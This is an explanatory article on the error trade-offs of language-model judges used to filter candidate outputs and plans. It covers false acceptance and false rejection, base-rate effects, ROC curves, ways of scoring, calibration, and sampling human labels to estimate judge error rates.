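# Error trade-offs when a language model judges and filters candidate plans and outputs

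## What a judge filter does and the two errors it makes

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write answers, programs and plans much faster than people can check them. Many developers therefore use a second model to do the checking, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". Often the judge acts as a filter, with its assessment determining whether to keep or discard an output. Like a spam filter, it can make the error of keeping a bad output or discarding a good one. Making the filter stricter usually reduces the first error and increases the second.

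### From candidates to a kept set

The generator is the model that produces the outputs, and each output, such as an answer, a program or a plan, is a candidate. The judge reads a candidate along with instructions about what counts as good, and returns a verdict or a score (the next section covers several ways to get a score from a language model). The filter puts candidates that score at or above a threshold into the kept set and discards the rest.

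Anthropic's *Code Review*, a plugin that looks for problems in proposed software changes, has all of these parts. Five reviewing agents write up possible problems, each finding gets a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the plugin posts only the findings that score at least 80, a default that users can change.

One example of a filter on answers is the verifier in Aletheia, a mathematics agent that checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's conjectures, and it returned 212 responses as potentially correct. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of them. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the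 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The share of good responses was therefore 31.5% if technical correctness is enough, or 6.5% if a response must also answer the intended question. The team graded nothing from the other 488 problems, so we don't know how many correct solutions the verifier rejected.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) uses a language model to judge plans before they are carried out in a simulated acetone plant. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated faults in a pump, a valve and the condenser cooling, and had a language model propose remedies of up to three commands, such as starting the standby pump. In a second call, the same model judged whether the plan addressed the suspected fault, pushed the controls in the right direction, stayed away from the plant's protective limits and was in proportion to the problem. The system sent only accepted plans to the plant,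 and sent none if the judge rejected four proposals.

This judge made both errors, letting through some plans that preceded a shutdown and blocking others that could have helped. In one scenario, repeated cuts in throughput and changes in pressure targets upset the balance between connected units, and a drum elsewhere in the process ran low after the original fault had gone. When GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes, the plant shut down in 11 of 20 fault scenarios with the judge, 9 without it, and 18 with no agent at all. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each scenario once, so the difference between 9 and 11 may be noise. On a different decision schedule, the same model had 6 shutdowns with the judge and 7 without.

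### Filtering and ranking

A filter judges each candidate on its own, whereas a ranker compares several and picks the best. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this distinction in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, although they note that people sometimes call rankers "verifiers" too.

Ranking and filtering depend on different properties of the score. Ranking uses only the order of the scores, and it always produces a winner, even when every candidate is bad. Filtering can keep all of the candidates or none of them, but it needs scores at the right level. If a judge scores every candidate ten points too high, it still picks the same winner, but a filter with a threshold of 80 will admit every candidate that deserved at least a 70.

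Many systems both filter and rank. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) generates questions for testing document search. It discards questions that fail any of five pass-or-fail checks, then ranks the rest on four other criteria and keeps the top one.

### Four outcomes and five quantities

Identifying a filter's errors requires a ground truth, a label that everyone agrees to treat as correct. It may come from software tests, a formal proof checker or careful human review. Comparing the filter's decision with that label gives four possible outcomes.

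| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidate | correct acceptance (share T of the good) | false rejection (share 1 − T of the good) |
| Bad candidate | false acceptance (share F of the bad) | correct rejection (share 1 − F of the bad) |

T is the fraction of good candidates that the filter accepts, and F is the fraction of bad candidates that it accepts. A perfect filter has T = 1 and F = 0. T and F need not add up to one because they are fractions of different groups.

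Three more quantities describe the whole pool. The base rate p is the share of candidates that are good before any filtering. Retention, A, is the share of all candidates that the filter accepts. Precision is the share of the accepted candidates that are good. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use the same T and F (they write π for the base rate), and the rest follows by counting:

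A = pT + (1 − p)F

precision = pT / A

If a judge passes 60% of the answers, the share that are actually good may be higher or lower than 60%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that for a judge with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, A equals the share of good answers only when that share is exactly 75%. A overstates the generator's quality when the share is below 75% and understates it when the share is above.

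### Which error is the "false positive"?

Most papers use terms from medical testing, such as "false positive", but they differ in what they count as a positive. When a positive means a good candidate, a false positive is a bad candidate that the judge accepted, but when a positive means a failure, it is a good candidate that the judge rejected.

Two papers found that models mostly erred by accepting something bad, but the papers give that error opposite names. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of answers and counts the error as a false positive. False positives dominated, making up roughly 60–65% of the errors of the three best judges. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) had 14 models decide whether programs satisfy given properties and counts the error as a false negative. False negatives outnumbered false positives in that study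 by 7.2 to 1.

| Plain name | If a good candidate is the "positive" | If a detected failure is the "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | false positive | false negative |
| False rejection | false negative | false positive |
| T | sensitivity, recall, true positive rate | specificity, true negative rate |
| F | false positive rate | false negative rate |

Papers on the same task can differ in which class they call positive. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, treat correct code as the positive class, the opposite of the convention in the program-property study. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated their experiment and used the terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance", which avoids the ambiguity.

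The meaning of "precision" also depends on which verdict counts as positive. Cho and Lee treat "fail" as the positive class and report a precision of 57.5% for the step that screens facts. This means that human reviewers agreed with 69 of the judge's 120 rejections and found the other 51 facts good. The reviewers also found that 112 of the 120 facts the judge had kept were good, so precision is 93% if "pass" is the positive class. Reading 57.5% as the quality of the kept data would greatly understate it.

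Whether a mistake is a false acceptance or a false rejection depends on what the candidate is. In Anthropic's plugin, the candidates are bug reports, so a "false positive", a mistaken report that the filter kept, is a false acceptance. If the candidates were the programs themselves, calling sound code faulty would be a false rejection.

### The same filter on a poorer pool

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are good, and the filter has T = 0.9 and F = 0.2. The filter keeps 270 of the good candidates and loses 30. It also keeps 140 of the 700 bad ones. In total it keeps 410 candidates, with a precision of 66%.

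On a harder task, suppose only 50 of the 1,000 candidates are good. The same filter keeps 45 good candidates and 190 bad ones, so precision falls to 19%. Precision falls because there are far more bad candidates for the judge to keep by mistake, even though it is still just as good at telling good from bad.

This is the base-rate effect. Filtering multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by T/F, which is 4.5 here, so odds of 300 to 700 become about 1.9 to 1, but odds of 50 to 950 become only about 0.24 to 1. To match the first pool's 66% precision on the second pool without losing more good candidates, the filter would have to cut F from 20% to about 2.5%.

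The effect is more work for a person who reads everything in the kept set. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures this workload as the number of accepted candidates an expert must read per valid one, which is 1 divided by precision. In the example, that number rises from 1.5 to 5.2.

When nearly all candidates are good, a large share of the rejections are wrong instead. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, runs judges over its products' output to flag failures for analysts. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, checked 4,002 flags from the original judges on a set of test cases and confirmed 24 of them, or 0.6%. Good judges have the same problem to a lesser degree. Farrag tested six recent models on short programs and found a false-rejection rate of 5.9% and a false-acceptance rate of 0.8%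 when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix. Even at these low error rates, a reviewer given 90 correct programs and 10 buggy ones would reject nearly all the buggy ones and about 5 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections would be wrong.

These calculations hold T and F fixed while p changes, but a real filter's T and F may change with p. Dorner and colleagues define both rates for a particular generator and question. This makes sense because a stronger generator may make subtler mistakes, and a harder problem may be harder to judge.

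### Moving along the curve, or getting a better one

If a judge gives scores, plotting T against F at every threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the strictest threshold accepts nothing, to (1, 1), where the most lenient accepts everything. If the scores are unrelated to quality, the curve is the straight diagonal between those points, and the candidates the filter keeps are no better than the pool they came from. The further the curve rises above the diagonal, the better the judge separates good candidates from bad ones.

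Changing the threshold moves the filter along its curve. Suppose a stricter threshold gives the example filter T = 0.7 and F = 0.05. From the pool with 300 good candidates, it keeps 210 good and 35 bad. Precision rises from 66% to 86%, but the number of good candidates lost rises from 30 to 90. A better judge might reach F = 0.05 with T still at 0.9, which would give a precision of 89% and lose only 30 good candidates. No threshold on the old judge can reach that point if it lies above the old judge's curve.

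Nie and colleagues measured a gap of this kind on solutions to competition mathematics problems. They compared how many invalid solutions each method could catch while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. The voting method asked the model gpt-oss-120b for many verdicts and used the share of "reject" votes as the score. It caught 38% of the invalid solutions. Having the same model first propose specific errors and then check each one caught 70%, and training the checker raised that to 90%. F therefore fell from 62% to 30% to 10%. The voting method improved with more votes, then levelled off.

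*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) compares judges built on Claude Haiku with Vouch, a system that decides which answers from AI-written simulators to release. When both released the same number of answers on the same 2,028 cases, one Haiku judge accepted 1.1% wrong answers and Vouch accepted 0.2%. Two other Haiku judges also did worse than Vouch, and no threshold closed the gap.

Precision depends on the ratio T/F, and two judges with the same ratio at lenient settings can have very different ratios at strict ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that it is impossible, in general, to predict from results at the lenient end how accurate the accepted answers become as the filter tightens. Someone who tests a filter at a lenient setting and plans to tighten it later therefore has to measure again.

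### Neither error is always the worse one

When new candidates are easy to generate, a false rejection requires little more than another attempt. Stroebl and colleagues make this argument for proof checkers, which never accept a wrong proof. Cho and Lee also prefer to err on the side of rejection, because a flawed question damages a benchmark more than a missing one does. Nie and colleagues worry more about false rejections on hard research problems, where valid solutions are rare, because rejecting one may lose a discovery, while accepting a bad one takes up some of an expert's reading time. How strict a filter should be depends on the harm each kind of error does as well as on the base rate.

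In the simulated acetone plant, both errors can end in a shutdown. If the judge blocks every plan, the plant runs as it would without an agent and shuts down in 18 of the 20 scenarios. But when a drum was leaking and an agent with no judge lowered the drum's target level, the plant shut down after about 23 minutes, when it would have run for about 46 without the agent.

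## Getting a usable score from the judge

The simplest output to request from a judge is a yes or a no, which gives the filter one value of T and one of F, with no threshold to adjust. To trace an ROC curve, or to make the filter stricter later, a developer needs a number for each candidate. The common ways of getting that number differ in how much compute they need and in how many distinct scores they produce, which limits how finely the developer can set the threshold.

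| What the judge returns | Cost per candidate | Different scores it can give |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | one call | 2 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | one call | 10 |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 100 | one call | up to 101, usually far fewer |
| Probability of the "yes" token | one call | almost any value |
| Share of "yes" over k calls | up to k times one call | k + 1 |
| Probability from a small classifier | from a tiny fraction of a call to about one call, sometimes plus training | almost any value |

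### Ratings and stated confidence

A judge given a wide scale may use only a few of its values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of the values. Similar answers to the same prompt tied in 66.5% of comparisons, although their reference scores tied in only 16.1%. A filter has to keep or drop tied candidates together. If 300 out of 1,000 candidates score exactly 80, raising the threshold from 80 to 81 drops all 300.

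When Landesberg had the same judge compare two answers side by side, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, so the judge could tell apart many answers it had rated the same. But a comparison only ranks candidates, which is not enough for a filter.

Another option is to ask the judge for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. A "yes" with 90% confidence becomes a score of 0.9, and a "no" with 90% confidence becomes 0.1. Researchers long advised against this because models overstated their confidence and favoured round numbers. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that telling the judge it has been overconfident in the past, and having it argue for "true" and for "false" before deciding, reduces both problems.

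### Token probabilities, repeated calls and small classifiers

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A developer who can see these probabilities can use the probability of "yes" as the score, even when the judge wrote "no". For ratings, the score can be the average weighted by probability, so if the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the score is 7.4.

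This takes one call and produces few ties, but many providers no longer allow it. According to Hsiao, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities, and Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five tokens at a time, down from 20. The method also works better for judges that answer immediately than for those that write out their reasoning first, because a single token's probability carries little information about a long argument.

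Calling the judge several times and taking the share of "yes" verdicts works with any model. Ten calls give scores in steps of 0.1. The price can grow more slowly than the number of calls if the provider charges for the input only once. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) averaged eight ratings from GPT-5.4 for five times the price of one. The judge had to find the best of four answers to each of about 1,700 questions, and averaging reduced ties from 353 to 77. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.5%, partly because Lail counted every tie as a mistake.

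Small classifiers can use much less computation. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained one to estimate the probability that a mathematical answer is correct from the generator's internal states. It scores 16 solutions in 0.006 seconds, whereas a language model that reads them all and writes out its choice takes about 130 seconds. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the judge's internal activations. The probe needs only one run of the judge, so it uses about a tenth of the computation of a ten-call vote, but the developer must have access to the activations and a set of labelled examples.

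Developers can also buy this kind of score. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, tested six "decision models" from companies including OpenAI, Perplexity and Cloudflare. These services are fast and cheap and return a probability, but their default cut-off of 0.50 often needs tuning.

### Noise and repeated error

Some of the error in a judge's score is noise, which changes from one call to the next. The rest repeats on every call, for example when the judge scores everything too low or keeps accepting the same plausible mistake. Averaging scores from more calls to the same judge reduces only the noise.

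Part of the noise comes from temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Setting it to zero reduces the noise but does not make most judges fully repeatable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict from 13.9% to 7.9%. The remaining changes probably come from rounding differences and how servers batch requests.

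More recent models vary a lot in how consistently they repeat their own judgments. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reran four Gemini and Claude judges at temperature zero. Claude Haiku changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10% overall and about 40% on close calls. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models each graded Thai bar-exam essays three times at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 means perfect self-agreement, Claude scored 0.998, Gemini 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877.

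A judge's consistency also depends on the task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 16 judges at temperature zero with their reasoning switched off. Average self-agreement was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had found much lower figures on MT-Bench, where even the most consistent of its three judges gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

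High self-agreement does not make a judge accurate. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement in Norman and colleagues' study, at 0.992. But when they showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would have chosen each position 50% of the time.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much each kind of error contributes. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. Differences among the essays and among their set topics explained 60% of the variation in scores. Noise between repeated calls explained 8%. The remaining 32% came from lasting differences between the judges, and about half of that was because some judges were harsher overall.

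The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below them. Their correlations with the human scores were still almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, because a constant shift doesn't affect correlation. It doesn't affect rankings either, but it can change which essays pass a fixed cutoff. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, wrongly rejected 56% of all the essays.

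Different judges can also share errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight judges on 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics questions. In a third of cases, at least six judges accepted the wrong answer. Taking the majority of nine calls, each to a judge picked at random, raised T from 93.1% to 95.5% but also raised F from 50.7% to 53.4%. A majority vote makes each candidate's most common verdict more likely to be the final one, even when that verdict is wrong.

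### How much averaging helps

To see how much damage noise can do, suppose the true quality of the candidates is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same mean and variance. The filter should keep the roughly 16% of candidates whose true quality is above 1.

A candidate that scores exactly 1 has a 24% chance of being good enough, meaning that its true quality is above 1. The chance is below half because most candidates have a quality near 0, so a score of 1 is more likely to come from a mediocre candidate whose score was raised by noise. Quality and noise have equal variance here, so the best estimate of the candidate's true quality is halfway between the average and the score, at 0.5. The variance around that estimate is also 0.5. A quality of 1 is therefore 0.5/√0.5 ≈ 0.71 standard deviations above the estimate,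 and the chance of exceeding it is 24%.

Averaging four independent readings cuts the noise variance to 0.25. If the average is 1, the best estimate rises to 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the remaining variance falls to 0.2. The chance that true quality is above 1 is then 33%. With more readings that still average 1, this chance approaches 50%, because a candidate measured perfectly at 1 is exactly at the threshold.

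Averaging several readings reduces both of the filter's errors. With a threshold of 1, a single reading gives T = 68% and F = 16%, while the average of four gives T = 78% and F = 7%. Averaging moves the filter to a better ROC curve, which changing the threshold cannot do.

None of this reduces error that all the readings share. If the four readings contain the same error, their average equals any one of them, and the chance stays at 24%. If half of the error variance is shared and half independent, four readings raise the chance to 27%, and no number of readings can raise it above 28%.

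*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for how much a panel of judges helps when their biases are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, then k judges remove as much bias as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 remove only as much bias as 1.1 independent judges. Averaging their scores still cuts the noise to 29% of a single judge's, so the scores look much steadier even though they are almost as biased.

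### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be useful in two ways. It is calibrated if people can read it as a probability, so that about 80% of the candidates scored 0.8 are good. It discriminates if good candidates tend to score higher than bad ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen good candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

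A judge can rank candidates well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Husain and Saha give the example of a model that estimates the chance that a conversation contains a failure, and returns 0.40 for every conversation with a failure and 0.10 for every sound one. Its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off of 0.30 would separate the two groups perfectly. But the scores are badly calibrated, and the default cut-off of 0.50 would catch none of the failures. Conversely, in a pool where 30% of the candidates are good, a judge that scores every candidate 0.30 is perfectly calibrated but useless as a filter, because it gives good and bad candidates the same score (an AUROC of 0.5).

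To check calibration, a developer needs candidates with ground-truth labels. The usual method sorts them into groups by score, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares each group's average score with the share of its candidates that are good. If one group has an average score of 0.9 and 70% of its candidates are good, the gap is 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size. It depends somewhat on how wide the groups are. The judge that always answers 0.30 would have an ECE of zero, the best possible value.

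The Brier score avoids the second problem. It is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a good candidate and 0 for a bad one. The constant judge gets 0.21, and a judge that gives every good candidate 1 and every bad one 0 gets 0.

### How well calibrated are current judges?

Judges with similar accuracy can have very different calibration. Hsiao asked ten models whether each of 2,700 texts was faithful to its source. With an ordinary prompt, the models' balanced accuracy, the average of T and 1 − F, was between 80.6% and 83.3%, but their calibration error ranged from 8.0% for GPT-4o to 17.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

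Hsiao's improved prompt lowered the calibration error for all ten models, to between 3.3% and 13.5%. The warning about overconfidence accounted for most of the reduction, while arguing both sides mainly spread the scores out. On average, the prompt lowered balanced accuracy by 1.8 points for the older models and raised it by 0.7 for the newer ones. GPT-5.4 still had a calibration error of 9.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 11.2%, so a stated 90% from these models needs checking before anyone relies on it.

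Which type of score is best calibrated depends on the model and the task. When GPT-5 compared pairs of answers, Landesberg found an average gap of 0.12 for its stated probabilities and 0.27 for its token probabilities. When Llama 70B picked the better of two answers to questions with an objectively correct answer, Radharapu and colleagues measured its confidence in its pick and found an ECE of 0.131 for stated confidence, 0.208 for the share of ten votes and 0.025 for the probe.

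Voting did poorly because ten identical votes show only that the verdict is repeatable, and the judge may be making the same mistake each time. The probe was too cautious on RewardBench, an easier benchmark that it had not seen in training. Its ECE there was 0.067, compared with 0.045 for stated confidence.

### Repairing the scores

If a judge discriminates well but is badly calibrated, a developer can often fix the scores without changing the judge. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant, chosen to fit a set of labelled examples. It is unrelated to the temperature setting used when generating text. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a constant of 1.75 for a small classifier that checks answers against a reference, which made the classifier's calibration nearly perfect. With that constant, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.84 and a score of 0.05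 becomes 0.16. The scaling keeps the candidates in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

The simplest way to correct a judge that is too harsh or too lenient is to add a fixed amount to its scores or subtract one from them. Sunkavalli estimated that amount from essays that people had already scored. Across the judges, the typical error on new essays fell from 191 points to 167 when the estimate used ten human-scored essays, and to 160 when it used a hundred.

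For Nova Lite with the pass mark of 600, a correction based on a hundred essays cut false rejections from 56% of all essays to 10%, but raised false acceptances from 1% to 16%. The correction removed the judge's general tendency to score too low, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold, but did not fix its errors on individual essays.

A score calibrated on one pool of candidates can be miscalibrated on another. Suppose 30% of the candidates in a pool are good, and a score of 0.8 correctly means an 80% chance of being good. The developer then uses the judge on a harder task where only 5% are good. Even if the judge scores good and bad candidates just as it did before, a score of 0.8 now means about a 33% chance of being good. The odds of good to bad in the pool fall from 3 to 7 to 1 to 19, and the odds for a candidate scored 0.8 fall by the same factor, from 4 to 1 to about 1 to 2.

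A new version of the judge can have a similar effect. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 had. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays after each update would reliably have caught four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

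## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

A developer needs a sample with ground-truth labels to estimate T and F, the shares of good and bad candidates that the filter accepts. Some users of LLM judges skip this check. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covered 49 studies, 13 of which had no human expert validate the judge. The median number of experts was three.

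### Drawing the sample

A developer can measure both error rates in five steps:

1. Run the finished filter, with its final prompt and threshold, on candidates from the generator and the tasks it will be used for.
2. Draw candidates at random from the accepted pile and from the rejected pile, and record what fraction of each pile the draw took.
3. Have people label these candidates without seeing the judge's verdict.
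4. Weight each label by the number of candidates it stands for, then calculate T and F separately, each with an interval.
5. Do the same for each kind of task.

How precisely a sample estimates T depends on how many good candidates it contains, and how precisely it estimates F depends on how many bad ones. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for T when the filter accepts 90% of the good candidates in a simple random sample. Wilson intervals work better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when a sample is small or a rate is close to 0 or 1.

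| Good candidates in the sample | Accepted | 95% interval for T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60–98% |
| 50 | 45 | 79–96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87–93% |

A sample that looks large enough may contain very few good candidates. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts with human labels on 50 answers from web-browsing agents, and the two matched on 48. But people had marked only 7 answers as correct, and the judge accepted 6 of those, which gives an interval for T from 49% to 97%. F is known more precisely because there were 43 wrong answers. The judge accepted 1 of them, which gives an interval from about 0.4% to 12%.

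If 5% of a pool is good, a random sample needs about 2,000 labels to include 100 good candidates. Taking more of the sample from the accepted candidates reduces the number of labels needed, because good candidates are more common there. In the poorer pool from the first section, 19% of accepted candidates were good, compared with 5% of all candidates. The sample still needs some rejected candidates, since all false rejections are among them.

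Developers can also focus their labelling on candidates on which two judges disagree. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), DeepSeek and Claude each judged the same 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the authors labelled all 252, plus 252 of the answers on which the judges agreed. The two groups were weighted by their frequency, so each label from the second group counted about 11 times as much as one from the first. DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.4% of answers and Claude on 90.0%. DeepSeek tended to err by rejecting answers that the person accepted, and Claude by accepting answers that the person rejected. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling by group to save labelling effort when judges rate search results.

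Weighting can change an estimate greatly, and it makes the estimate imprecise if a large group has few labels. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts labelled both arms of an experiment on 22 questions and found a gain of 24.9 points. The sample overrepresented questions on which the judge had rated the arms very differently. After weighting, the estimate for all 179 questions fell to 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0. Only two of the labelled questions came from the 88 on which the judge had rated the arms the same, so each represented 44 questions.

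An overall figure can also hide poor performance on one kind of task. A T of 80% could mean 95% on two thirds of the good candidates and 50% on the rest. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges on several benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Similarly, good performance in English is weak evidence that a judge performs well in Telugu or Yorùbá. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found papers that used a judge in several languages without comparing its judgments with people's in every language.

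### Why plain agreement misleads

Many papers report only agreement, the share of candidates on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. Agreement equals pT + (1 − p)(1 − F), so it depends almost entirely on F when good candidates are rare. If 5% of the candidates are good, a filter that rejects everything agrees with the labels 95% of the time, even though its T is zero. Rejecting everything would have given 86% agreement on the web agents' answers.

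The same thing happens when bad candidates are rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could replace people in checking BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs used to measure knowledge of grammar. A checker should have flagged about 5.5% of the pairs. The models agreed with the human majority on 93.7–95.3% of pairs, about the same as a checker that flagged nothing (94.5%). They caught only 9–20% of the pairs they should have flagged, so F was at least 80%.

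A single human checker agreed with the majority on only 86.9% of pairs, so someone choosing by agreement would have preferred the models. But the human made a different trade-off. They found 47% of the bad pairs, though only 16% of their flags were correct. T and F show this trade-off, which can't be seen from agreement alone.

A common improvement is Cohen's kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

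κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. According to Norman and colleagues, a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a κ of only about 0.48. But κ also changes with the base rate, even when the judge's accuracy on each class stays the same. A filter that accepts 90% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones (T = 0.9, F = 0.2) has a κ of 0.63 when 30% of candidates are good and 0.25 when 5% are good.

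κ also doesn't show which error is more common. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), when the judge disagreed with most of the human labellers, it had almost always rejected an answer they considered correct. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), which checked facts in meeting summaries, 87–94% of the judge's errors were false acceptances.

### When the labellers disagree

Labelling mistakes distort the measured rates most when one class is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are good, and a labeller gets 5% of each class wrong. The labeller marks about 47 of the good candidates as good, but also about 47 of the 950 bad ones, so half of the "good" labels are wrong. If the filter actually passes 90% of good candidates (T = 0.9) and 20% of bad ones (F = 0.2), and its errors are unrelated to the labeller's, the measured T will be about 0.55. Having a second person check the roughly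 95 candidates labelled good would remove most of this error.

Some tasks are too vague for anyone to label reliably. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human annotators labeled 90 items about astronomy and agreed at a κ of only about 0.2. Two leading models agreed with each other at κ = 0.60, so a developer who compared only models would have thought the labels much more reliable than they were. The paper recommends measuring agreement between people before scoring any judge. The Redpine evaluation set minimums for expert agreement in advance, at 0.80 and 0.667. The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49, so the evaluation drew no conclusion about whether the judges were adequate.

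When people disagree, one way to assess the judge is to check whether it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. But developers often compare the judge with a majority label and the people with one another, which favors the judge. Suppose three people and a judge are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. Any two of the people will agree 68% of the time. The majority of the three is right about 90% of the time, so the judge agrees with the majority about 74% of the time and looks better than a person, even though they are equally accurate.

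*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes fairer ways to compare a judge with human annotators. One treats the judge as an additional rater and compares it with each person separately. Another holds out each person in turn and scores that person in the same way as the judge. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, the four annotators had an average κ of 0.63 with each other and the judge had 0.70 with their majority. This difference doesn't show that the judge was better than an annotator, because the first figure compares individuals with each other and the second compares the judge with a majority.

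The judge's κ rose to 0.93 on the answers where all four annotators agreed. Unanimous labels are more reliable, but using only these leaves out the hard cases, so T and F will probably make the judge look better than it is on the whole pool. A developer can report both figures along with the share of candidates left out.

The choice of labellers can matter as much as their number. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared judge scores for summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation with the experts' average rating reached 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers' average never exceeded 0.053. Merging the two groups' ratings would have hidden this difference.

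Sometimes the criteria have more than one reasonable reading. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, found that forcing labellers to choose one rating in such cases can lead a developer to select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the best one available. One remedy is to let labellers mark every verdict they would accept.

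### How much the labellers need to overlap

One person's labels are enough to calculate T and F, and a second person can label part of the sample to check how reliable those labels are. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 responses and another labelled 100 of them. On one question with four possible answers, the judge's κ with human labels was a low 0.52, but the two experts' κ with each other was only 0.54, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the question rather than the judge.

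Two people have to label enough of the same candidates for the estimate of their agreement to be fairly precise. If they agree on 80% of 100 shared candidates, the 95% interval runs from 71% to 87%. With 30 shared candidates, it runs from 63% to 90%. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) warns that when few items have two labels, the estimate of human agreement can be the larger source of uncertainty in evaluating the judge.

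Formally testing whether a judge can replace a person requires more overlap between human labellers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced a test that leaves out each labeller in turn and compares how well the judge and that person match the remaining people. The test allows the judge to be slightly worse because the judge is cheaper. It needs a group of people who have all labelled the same items, with enough items per person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people labelled only 10 pairs each, too few to test the judge against each person.

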